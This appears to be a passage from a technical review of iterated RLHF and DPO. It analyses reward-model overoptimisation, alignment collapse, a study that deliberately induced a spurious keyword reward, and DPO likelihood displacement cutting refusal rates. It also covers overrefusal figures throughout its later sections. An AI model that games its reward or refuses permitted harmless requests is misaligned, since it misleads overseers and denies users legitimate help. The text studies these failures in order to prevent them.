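
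## Whether retraining on fresh labels repairs the reward model

Developers can correct a reward model that misjudges the current policy's answers by collecting labels on those answers in the next round and training a new reward model on them. This is the main reply to the second premise, and Bai and colleagues gave it as their reason for repeating the cycle. They expected their best policy to supply the high-scoring answers that their data lacked. Meta's researchers had a similar reason for collecting new comparisons of Llama 2's answers every week. A reward model can lose accuracy quickly once the policy's answers change, so they used answers from the latest version before each new round of tuning.

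Retraining on fresh labels can fail to repair the reward model in two ways. New comparisons may replace or outnumber the old ones, so that the reward model improves on recent answers and gets worse on the rest. An error can also pass from the reward model into the policy and stay there. For example, a policy that has learned to add needless warnings will put them in both answers of the next pair, so the labeller's choice between the two will provide no evidence about whether the warnings are wanted.

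### How correct labels can still mislead

The earlier example of warnings shows how this can happen even if labellers never make a mistake. Suppose people like an answer one point more for each warning up to two, then one point less for each warning after that. As before, the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per warning.

- **Round 1:** The answers contain up to two warnings. The model learns to add a point for each, which is right for these answers, and the policy ends up writing five to seven.
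- **Round 2:** Labellers compare the new answers and prefer fewer warnings. A model trained only on these comparisons subtracts a point for each warning, and the policy stops writing them.
- **Round 3:** Labellers see answers with one warning or none, and prefer one. The model goes back to adding a point.

Each reward model is accurate on the answers it was trained on, yet the policy swings between giving too many warnings and giving none. Training on the comparisons from all rounds does not fix the reward model. With equal numbers from the first two rounds, the opposing preferences cancel out, and warnings no longer affect the reward.

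A more flexible model could fit both sets of labels, but those labels still wouldn't show whether two warnings are better than five, because no labeller compared such answers. Labels on pairs that combine answers from different versions of the policy would show this. Bai and colleagues could make such comparisons because they kept several versions in use at once.

### A simulation of four rounds

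Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested these choices in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The "gold" reward model that supplied the labels had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of the policy's answers to 1,000 general instructions. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL penalty's weight was 0.0001, so it barely restrained the policy. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. The researchers ran most configurations with eight random seeds, but used four for the configuration that used only the latest data and restarted the policy.

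When each round kept all the earlier data and restarted the policy, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over successive rounds, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. These gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design.

In the first round, once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point (nats are the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), its gold score collapsed and fell below zero. Repetition prevented this when the policy restarted each round. Its later versions kept positive gold scores even at high KL, whichever data the proxy used. The 200-nat figure is not a general safety limit, since KL divergence depends on the models and the length of their answers.

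| Design choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds, an equal sample from each round, or the latest round only | Keeping all was best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling was slightly better than using only the latest. |
| Reward model | The latest model, the mean or minimum of all models' scores, or an average of their weights | Results were similar with small models. With larger ones, the mean and the minimum came close to keeping all the data. |
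| Starting policy | The original supervised model, the previous round's policy, or a blend | Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable. |

#### Keeping, sampling or dropping old comparisons

By the fourth round, the proxy that kept all the data had learned from 4,000 comparisons, while the others had learned from 1,000. Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to the known benefit of larger datasets. Comparing the equal-sample proxy with the latest-round proxy is a fairer test of whether old comparisons matter, because both had the same number of pairs, and in that test the old comparisons helped only slightly.

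The proxy reward models did nearly as well without the old data, which is mild evidence against the fear of forgetting. Each proxy started from the same checkpoint rather than from the previous round's model, so dropping a comparison removed it completely from the proxy's training. Keeping the old data is still sensible, because developers have already paid for the labels.

Another reason to keep old pairs, even when new ones outnumber them, is that they still contribute to the ranking loss. If the reward model starts to rank an old pair wrongly, the loss on that pair rises and training moves the model back toward the correct ranking, but only if the pair is still in the training data.

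#### Restarting the policy or continuing

Continuing from the previous policy preserves both the progress and the mistakes of earlier rounds. In the simulation, the continued policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A policy trained on comparisons sampled in the same way, but restarted each round, improved every time, so the sampling was not the problem. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which leaves few different answers to train on.

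The blended option starts each round part of the way from the last starting point to the last trained policy:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

The blend applies to the models' weights, and $\eta=1$ means continuing from the last policy. On average, blending steadily improved results, especially with larger reward models, but it could not repair the runs that had overoptimised most.

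Restarting the policy removes the bad behaviors it learned but keeps the labels that exposed them. For example, a policy that had learned to write seven warnings loses that behavior, but the next reward model can still be trained on the comparisons that counted against it.

#### Why the discrepancy rises again

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled each set of scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

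$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two proxy scores, $g$ and $g'$ are two gold scores, and $k$ is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions match, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero.

When all the data was kept and the policy was restarted, the discrepancy first fell during policy training and then rose again at high KL. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. The likely reason is that the newest labels describe the previous policy's answers. The restarted policy starts some distance from those answers, moves towards them, and then goes past them to kinds of answers that no labeller has seen. Fresh labels therefore repair the reward model on the kinds of answers the previous policy gave, but not on the new kinds the next policy reaches.

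The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a weak test of calibration. Rescaling the scores hides overconfidence, because doubling every score leaves the rescaled scores unchanged. The MMD also does not depend on which answer received which score, so a proxy that gave the right scores to the wrong answers would have an MMD of zero. The simulation therefore supports the claim that retraining reduces overoptimisation, but does not show whether it makes the reward model's probabilities more accurate.

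### Fresh labels from people

Repeated rounds usually add data, so a better policy may simply reflect a larger dataset. Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to rule this out. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings, each using about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The first used only comparisons from their early models, while the second used an even split of early, rejection-sampling and online data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

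With the number of labels held fixed, replacing two-thirds of the old comparisons with newer ones improved the policy. This fits the simulation, where both old and new comparisons were useful. Bai and colleagues did not test the newest data alone, so the experiment can't show how much the remaining third of old comparisons contributed. Each run also drew some of its policy-training prompts from its own comparison data, so better prompts may account for part of the gain. The experiment measured the policy's helpfulness, so it supports relabelling but doesn't show that the reward model became better calibrated.

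Training only on recent answers can make a model lose abilities, as happened with Llama 2. For each of the first three versions after supervised training, Meta's researchers sampled answers from the previous version, used a reward model to pick the best, and trained on those. The model improved overall, but the researchers noticed from reading its answers that the third version, RLHF-V3, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. They then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set, and reported that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance.

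In that case, the set of answers used to train the policy had narrowed, not the comparisons used to train the reward model. The same thing could happen to a reward model if a rare kind of answer disappeared from the latest comparisons. Average accuracy would barely change, so developers might not notice unless they kept a test for that kind of answer.

### When the loop preserves an error

Retraining might eventually reach a point where another round changes nothing. Wolf and colleagues describe this using performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they will later meet. A reward model with parameters $\phi^*$ is stable if it is still the best fit to the answers that training against it produces:

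$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of prompts and answers after policy training, and $\ell$ is the reward model's loss. Repeated retraining will reach such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. PPO can break that condition because a slight change in scores may give a very different answer the highest score. In the warnings example, the policy swings from seven warnings to none and never settles.

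A stable loop can also settle in a bad place. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's answers will shape the next version of it. They derive a correction for this. In its simplest practical form, where the reward model learns from ratings of single answers, the correction added to an answer's score is:

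$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}\, r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

The first factor is how far the learned score $r$ exceeds the true quality $U$. The second is how strongly training on this answer would change its score. The correction therefore penalizes overrated answers, especially those whose scores would drop quickly with another round of training. Without it, according to Gauthier and colleagues, the policy shifts toward overrated answers, and retraining on them can reinforce the errors that caused the shift.

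In a simulation testing this, an "answer" was a list of ten numbers and true quality peaked at one point. The reward model, a small neural network, trained on a store of only 50 labelled answers and received five new ones in each of 4,000 rounds. The ordinary policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Drift was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model often fixed much of the problem without any correction. This matches the warnings example, in which a model limited to a fixed amount per warning could not fit what people wanted.

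The test with language models was more modest. It used a policy with about a billion parameters and trained only the last part of the reward model, which limited how much it could learn. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the corrected policy beat the ordinary one in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. That version needed the simulated labeller's true preferences. A version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won 55%. These results show that the correction can help, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary retraining fails, since a policy can lose such comparisons and still have improved over its starting point.

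#### Errors shared by both answers

Fresh comparisons are least useful when both answers have the same flaw. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created this situation by training a 7-billion-parameter policy so that its better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. GPT-4.1, which ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, did not favour the keyword when the content was otherwise similar, but the reward model learned to reward the keyword as well as quality.

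The researchers then ran five rounds, keeping all the comparisons and restarting the policy each time. The keyword spread about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth.

The new labels weakened the reward model's mistaken preference for the keyword by diluting the misleading pairs, not by directly teaching it that the keyword was irrelevant. By the end of the early rounds, nearly every answer contained the keyword, so most new pairs had it in both answers and carried no information about whether it mattered. In the first dataset, 41% of pairs had the keyword only in the preferred answer. If every later pair had contained it in both answers, that share would have fallen to about 14% by the fifth round. Dilution can also erase useful lessons. The repair had a downside, since answer quality improved more slowly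 in the fifth round.

A policy that hedges every answer could cause the same problem. Labellers might strongly prefer direct answers, but they could not express that preference if both answers in every pair were hedged. Restarting the policy would help only if someone also compared its new answers before it began hedging again. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether their effect arises in ordinary training, where a flaw would usually be less strongly linked to quality.

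The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that updating the reward model and policy together reduces the mismatch between them, but that the pair can still converge on a new and less visible way of earning high scores. It also stresses the need for outside human preference data, because signals that a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable judge.

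### Larger models and more frequent updates

If labels are always one policy behind, shorter rounds should reduce the gap. *Cooper* (2025) gives an example from mathematics, where researchers can check a policy's answers. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120 of training, as rewards jumped to nearly 1. When researchers updated the reward model alongside the policy, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%. Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but safety training has no such answer key.

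In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale at Google DeepMind. Their policy had 9 billion parameters, and their labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The labeller chose randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so its labels on near-ties were inconsistent, as people's often are.

Asghari and colleagues describe three schedules. The offline schedule collects every comparison from the starting policy. The periodic schedule collects 25,600 comparisons at a time, keeps all of them, and retrains both the reward model and the policy from their starting points. The online schedule adjusts both models after every 64 comparisons, without restarting either. According to Asghari and colleagues, periodic retraining improves on the offline schedule, and by more when the periods are shorter, but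 each restart adds computation.

Online updating avoids that drawback but again raises the question of whether a policy can safely continue training from its last version. Policies trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every signal used to train the policy and by tying the policy to a moving average of its own recent weights. Their full method, which also selects informative pairs to label, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match an offline policy trained on 200,000. Continuing from the last version can therefore work if something keeps training stable, even though it failed in the smaller simulation. But the same artificial labeller supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the test could not reveal the labeller's flaws.

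Developers can also update a reward model without new labels. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model on old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is likely to produce. Doing this every few policy updates improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires the probabilities that the original policy gave to its answers and, like other reweighting methods, cannot cover answer styles missing from the old data.

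### What changes when the labels concern safety

One multi-round comparison does use safety data. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) put Alpaca2-7B through three rounds of RLHF and, separately, three rounds of DPO. These rounds made its answers more useful but left them unsafe. The researchers also tried having a second model, the Aligner, rewrite the current policy's answers, and used each original answer and its rewrite as a training pair. This improved both safety and helpfulness.

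The poor result for ordinary rounds seems to conflict with *Safe RLHF*, in which three rounds made harmful answers rare. The difference may be that Dai and colleagues labelled answers from each new policy, while Ji, Chen and colleagues' ordinary rounds reused a three-round dataset that earlier researchers had collected from other models. Those rounds therefore had no fresh labels on Alpaca2-7B's own answers, so their failure is evidence against stale labels and supports relabelling. The Aligner pairs also had a second advantage. Each contained an answer and an attempt to improve it, and these can differ even when two answers sampled from the policy would be nearly the same.

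The four-round simulation is a less certain guide to safety. Its gold model applied one standard throughout, whereas people's guidelines and habits change. The gold model could also rank any two answers, however similar, while people disagree about many pairs of safe answers. The results were average scores on general instructions, which might barely change if one answer in a hundred became dangerous. They could also be too pessimistic for larger reward models, which tend to overoptimise less. None of the later experiments repeats the full comparison with larger models and human safety labels.

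Restarting the policy also creates a problem in safety training that the simulation would not expose. A restarted policy has no safety training, so many of its first answers may be harmful. If the reward model was trained only on a round like the third in *Safe RLHF*, its data may include few such answers. Old comparisons that include unsafe answers could therefore matter much more in safety training than their small benefit in the simulation suggests. A policy that continues from the previous round depends less on these comparisons at first, but it may still refuse too much.

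Fresh labels may also add little if the labelling instructions stay the same. Bai and colleagues doubted that more harmlessness data would fill the gap at the high end of that range, because a plain refusal might already count as the least harmful answer. Labellers would then keep choosing the refusal, even when comparing newer answers.

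## Online and iterative DPO on ever safer answers

DPO has no separate reward model that later rounds could damage, so any harm from comparing similar safe answers directly affects the policy. Such harm can occur, but in the best-known case the policy refused dangerous requests less often, whereas the argument implies that it would refuse too much.

### From a pair to an update

The policy objective given earlier has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

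$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The remaining term is DPO's implicit reward. Putting it into the ranking loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

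As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) sets out, each pair then pushes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\beta\Delta$ is the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward. The factor in front is the pair's weight. It is $0.5\beta$ when the two answers are level, $0.12\beta$ when the preferred one leads by two points and $0.88\beta$ when it trails by two.

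When a round begins, the policy is usually identical to its reference model, so the preferred answer has no lead over the rejected one in any pair, and every pair has the same weight. A choice between two near-identical refusals therefore counts as much at first as a choice between a refusal and instructions for fraud, however unsure the labeller was. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

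### Where new answers and labels come from

Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often with answers from other models. *sDPO* (2024) splits such a set into steps and uses the policy from each step as the reference for the next. Iterative DPO samples new answers from the current policy at the start of each round. *DREAM* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several sampled answers. It resamples after every round because the distance between those two answers can shift. Online DPO resamples even more often, in some versions for every batch.

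The new pairs need labels, so iterative DPO usually reintroduces a judge or reward model, along with any bias it has towards refusals. Ordinary DPO uses only the judge's rankings, as rejection sampling does, so overconfidence does no damage if it leaves the rankings unchanged.

### When both answers are refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give the main evidence that pairs of similar answers can do harm. They study likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers become less likely on average even though the training loss falls. This is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

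The researchers ran their safety experiment on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests. Each model gave two answers to each of 435 unsafe prompts, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

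The researchers then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts, solely to make the models refuse. But on those same prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on the held-out prompts. The training took only about a dozen updates, with about 370 pairs in batches of 32.

The experiment ran only one round, but it resembles a later one because the starting models had already been through their developers' safety training. The researchers chose the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, and a lower one might have done less damage.

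#### A three-answer example

Suppose a policy can give three answers to the request about the mother's bank account, and it represents only one feature, how strongly an answer reads as a refusal. The feature's value is 3 for the curt refusal, 2 for the fuller one and −1 for instructions for fraud. When training moves the policy along this feature, each answer's log-probability changes by the answer's value times the size of the move, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

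Labellers prefer the fuller refusal to the curt one. DPO therefore moves the model in the direction of the preferred answer minus the rejected one, 2 − 3 = −1, which is away from refusing.

| Answer | Strength | Start | After a move of −0.5 | After a move of −1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fuller refusal (preferred) | 2 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 3 | 45% | 23% | 6% |
| Instructions for fraud | −1 | 10% | 38% | 77% |

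The fuller refusal starts out as likely as the curt one and ends up 2.7 times as likely, so the loss falls throughout. The harmful answer gains the most, although it appears in no pair. A mixed pair, in which the fuller refusal is preferred to the instructions for fraud, would have the opposite effect. A move of +0.3 would then cut the harmful answer's probability from 10% to 4%, and the curt refusal would gain the most.

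Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained to answer with a single word. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its steepest drop. After five updates, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average. By the 25th, most of the probability had gone to a lower-case "no", so the shift toward "Yes" was temporary in that case.

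In the example, labellers prefer the gentler refusal. If they preferred the curt one, the same reasoning would predict fewer harmful answers. But Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random, so a consistent preference for gentler refusals cannot be the full explanation.

#### Filtering out similar pairs

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues trace displacement partly to hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers the network computes as it reads each word fragment. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected answers. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is:

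$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score predicts more displacement. The same arithmetic on the example's strengths gives $2 \times 3 - 2^2 = 2$ for the two refusals and $2 \times (-1) - 2^2 = -6$ for the mixed pair.

Computing the scores takes one pass over the data. The researchers adjusted the scores for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but filtering increased refusals more.

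However, keeping 5% of the 370 pairs leaves only about 18, which fit in a single batch. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so a developer would have to discard at least 85% of the labels.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) shows that removing the safe-safe and unsafe-unsafe pairs from a safety dataset made a DPO-trained model much safer, but removing the safe-safe pairs badly hurt its helpfulness. Safe-safe pairs are the most likely to cause displacement, but they are also the ones that teach a model which safe answer is more useful.

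Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained on pairs of two harmful answers. Early rounds might carry a similar risk, since in *Safe RLHF* they contained many pairs of two unsafe answers.

### What later work confirms and disputes

Many groups have seen DPO lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report this and proposes losses designed to prevent it.

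There is less agreement about the cause. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes displacement to the rejected answer, which can dominate the update because the logarithm is steeper at low probabilities. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that one update on one pair works as intended, raising the probability of the preferred answer and others of similar meaning and lowering that of the rejected one. On this account, displacement may arise when updates on some pairs in a dataset affect the answers in others.

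Razin and colleagues did get displacement from a single prompt, but they trained for 100 updates and included pairs of words with similar meanings. So the two results may be compatible.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers attribute displacement to pairs of similar answers but measure similarity differently. In tests on general instructions, Razin and colleagues found that one measure, CHES, correctly ordered groups of pairs by how much displacement they caused, while the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other predicted displacement poorly.

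DPO can also fail when the two answers in each pair clearly differ. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes DPO on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, using pairs in which a good refusal was preferred to the model's own harmful answer. Training accuracy reached nearly 100%, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

The preferred answers' implicit reward rose by 0.85, so displacement was not the problem there. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their log-probability rose by 8.5, making a typical preferred answer about 5,000 times as likely. The refusals must have been so improbable at the start that even this increase was not enough. Such a model needs to learn to refuse before DPO can refine how it refuses, and the project taught it to do so by training it directly on refusals.

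DPO can also make a safe model too cautious. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), one DPO stage improved safety but cut accuracy on an overrefusal test from 91.84% to 80.67%. DPO's effect on an already safe model therefore depends on the preference pairs. To counter overrefusal, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) includes some pairs in which the chosen response is a helpful answer to a harmless prompt and the rejected response is a needless refusal.

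### Why fresh answers help

Most of the work supporting training on fresh answers dates from 2024. Guo et al. used a language model to label pairs of answers that the current policy had just produced, and found that this improved on offline DPO. Xiong et al. and Dong et al. developed iterative versions that used a reward model to label the pairs. Tajwar et al. found that on-policy answers help most when the starting policy rarely gives the best answers.

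Yuda Song and colleagues explained the advantage of online methods through coverage, or how well the data represent the answers a policy might give. Offline DPO needs data that cover essentially every possible answer, because its loss does not directly control answers outside the data. Online methods need only cover answers near the reference policy, because they keep checking the current policy's answers during training.

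Coverage helps explain the fall in refusals. Comparing two refusals provides no information about harmful answers, so a fixed set of such pairs cannot stop harmful answers from becoming more common, but fresh samples could. In the three-answer example, 10% of answers were harmful at the start, so 18% of randomly sampled pairs would have contained one harmful and one harmless answer. Once the harmful share reached 38%, 47% of pairs would contain one of each, giving the next round many more of the comparisons needed to reduce that share. Razin and colleagues did not test this, and users would still see harmful answers if developers released the policy between rounds.

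Some evidence suggests that repeated sampling improves safety. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports that iterative DPO, using new answers and a learned reward model, became about as safe as PPO. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), a related method, lowered the harm scores assigned by a cost model over three rounds of self-play. Even the first round gave better results than training without self-play.

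### A policy's own answers and other models' answers

Answers from a stronger model would add contrast to the pairs, but as described earlier, they can make the trained model less safe. *More is Less* gives a likely reason. When every preferred answer came from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the model in training, the loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier could also separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones by a wide margin. The model could apparently lower the loss by copying GPT-4o's style without learning what made an answer safe. When both answers came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly. Scores on general tests hardly differed between the two methods, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

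This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues, who got good results from human-labelled pairs of answers by various other models. The difference may be that both the refusals and the harmful answers in their data came from many models, so style was a poor guide to which answer was preferred. They also used a learning rate one-fifth as high for those pairs, which may explain some of the difference. Together, the two papers suggest that the answers in a good safety pair differ clearly in safety and as little as possible in anything else.

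#### Re-ranking old answers

Sampling and scoring new answers takes a lot of computation. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to avoid most of this computation in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. They assume that DPO changes which answers a policy favours much more than it changes the range of answers it can give. If so, developers can sample once and keep updating the preferences between the stored answers.

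Deng and colleagues' scorer applies a small classifier to the policy's hidden states at each layer, and it continues to train as the policy changes. For each pair, it estimates a probability $\gamma$ that one answer is preferable. Training then uses $\gamma$ as the target, whereas ordinary DPO uses 100%. A pair's weight becomes $\beta(\gamma - \sigma(\beta\Delta))$, which is zero at the start of training for a perfect tie ($\gamma = 0.5$), so two equally good refusals would cause no update then. This might also reduce displacement, but Deng and colleagues did not test for that.

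The table gives the average share of answers that two safety classifiers marked unsafe, across three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | Before training | Offline DPO | Re-ranking | Online DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.1% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.4% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.1% | 10.8% | 5.9% | 4.8% |

For the 7B models, online DPO, which resampled answers every epoch, needed 688 times as much computation as simple supervised training, while re-ranking needed 2.1 times as much. Re-ranking closed half the gap between offline and online DPO for Llama 2 7B and about four-fifths of it for Qwen.

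Re-ranking probably accounts for only part of the gain over the offline baseline. That baseline used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, while the new method used pairs built from the model's own answers. When Deng and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on Llama 2 7B with pairs built by their scorer, the unsafe share was 22.8%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore seems to come from better pairs.

The assumption that answers stay stable is also less reliable over several rounds, because neither re-ranking nor reweighting can cover kinds of answer missing from the stored data.

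### Safety and refusals over several rounds

Three projects have published safety results for each round of DPO, and all three limited the number of near-ties. Han and colleagues dropped every pair whose answers had the same safety score. For Llama-3-8B, the average score on two safety benchmarks rose from 68.8 to 78.3 in the first round, but only to 79.0 and 79.4 in the next two. They did not report overrefusal.

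*STAIR* (2025) ran three rounds in which the policy reasoned step by step and rated its own answers. It paired two reasoning steps only if their values differed by more than a threshold and the better one was good enough. The loss also directly rewarded the preferred text. For Llama-3.1-8B, a score for resisting attacks rose from 0.65 before training to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88 after the three rounds. Using all the prompts in a single round gave 0.73, so the repetition itself seems to have helped.

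*STAIR* did not measure overrefusal directly either, since it used only the harmful half of XSTest. A test of judgement about privacy gives an indirect sign, because a method that refused harmless privacy questions had scored very badly on it. Llama's score on this test fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third.

Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) reported both safety and overrefusal in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*. They ran five rounds on medical prompts, about a fifth of them harmless. In each round, a judge labelled the policy's answers as accepting, cautious or refusing. They trained the policy first with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, and then with DPO, and took whichever version scored better into the next round.

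Nghiem and colleagues expected the policy to refuse more and more, which would have left them with too few contrasting answers. They therefore had the original model write the second answer in every DPO pair, with instructions to behave differently from the first. This kept the contrast, but it made the pairs only partly on-policy.

Each cell below gives the safety score (0 to 1), followed by the share of harmless prompts that the policy refused or answered with caution. GPT-4o-mini made these judgments separately from the training labels. The figures are for the version that advanced to the next round or, after the fifth round, would have advanced.

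| Policy | Training judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3B | Itself | 0.67, 19% | 0.65, 11% | 0.67, 7% | 0.76, 12% | 0.81, 22% |
| Llama-8B | Itself | 0.70, 19% | 0.72, 19% | 0.73, 17% | 0.75, 25% | 0.74, 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Itself | 0.59, 17% | 0.62, 14% | 0.59, 17% | 0.62, 22% | 0.62, 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned Llama-3B | 0.64, 23% | 0.77, 45% | 0.79, 39% | 0.80, 33% | 0.80, 33% |
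| Meditron-8B | Itself | 0.78, 81% | 0.78, 78% | 0.82, 55% | 0.82, 57% | 0.82, 53% |
| Meditron-8B | Fine-tuned Llama-3B | 0.66, 32% | 0.71, 33% | 0.69, 32% | 0.72, 43% | 0.71, 46% |

Every policy ended with a higher safety score than it had after the first round, but changes in overrefusal varied by model. Overrefusal rose late for both Llama models. When Meditron, a medical model, judged itself, its overrefusal was highest after the first round, at 81%, and fell to 53% over later rounds. These rounds combined KTO with DPO, so the figures don't isolate the effect of DPO.

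Developers who relied on the training judge would have badly misread how often their policy refused harmless requests. With the fine-tuned Llama-3B as judge, Meditron's overrefusal rose from 32% to 46%, but that judge put it at only 4% in the first round and 9% in the last. Llama-8B overestimated the problem when it judged itself. By the fifth round, it classed 74% of its answers to harmless prompts as cautious or refusing, while GPT-4o-mini classed only 28% of them that way.

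## Whether the shift causes overrefusal

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, but it is much harder to show that repeated rounds do this by changing the comparisons, as the third premise claims. Several experiments have produced severe overrefusal in a single stage of training, and the best-documented cases at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI can be explained without repeated rounds. But the OpenAI case shows how a gap in the comparisons can lead to overrefusal, and later rounds could create a similar gap.

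### What counts as overrefusal

A refusal is justified when any useful answer would help someone do serious harm, and it is overrefusal when the request deserved an answer. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to combine, a refusal is overrefusal, and so is a reply that only urges caution. A full list that also advises opening a window is hedged, but it still answers the question.

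Whether a partial answer is appropriate depends on the developer's rules. The OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe allows a model to give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, but no instructions. The researchers graded safe answers from 1 to 4: 1 for a flat refusal, 2 for general safety advice, 3 for a partial answer or a concrete alternative, and 4 for a full answer.

Other researchers count refusals differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, count partial refusals and overly cautious replies as failures and call them "pseudo-compliance". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would miss an evasive answer that contains none of them. Meta's researchers exclude refusals that reflect a real limit, such as a chatbot saying it cannot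 join a video call.

### Tests and recent scores

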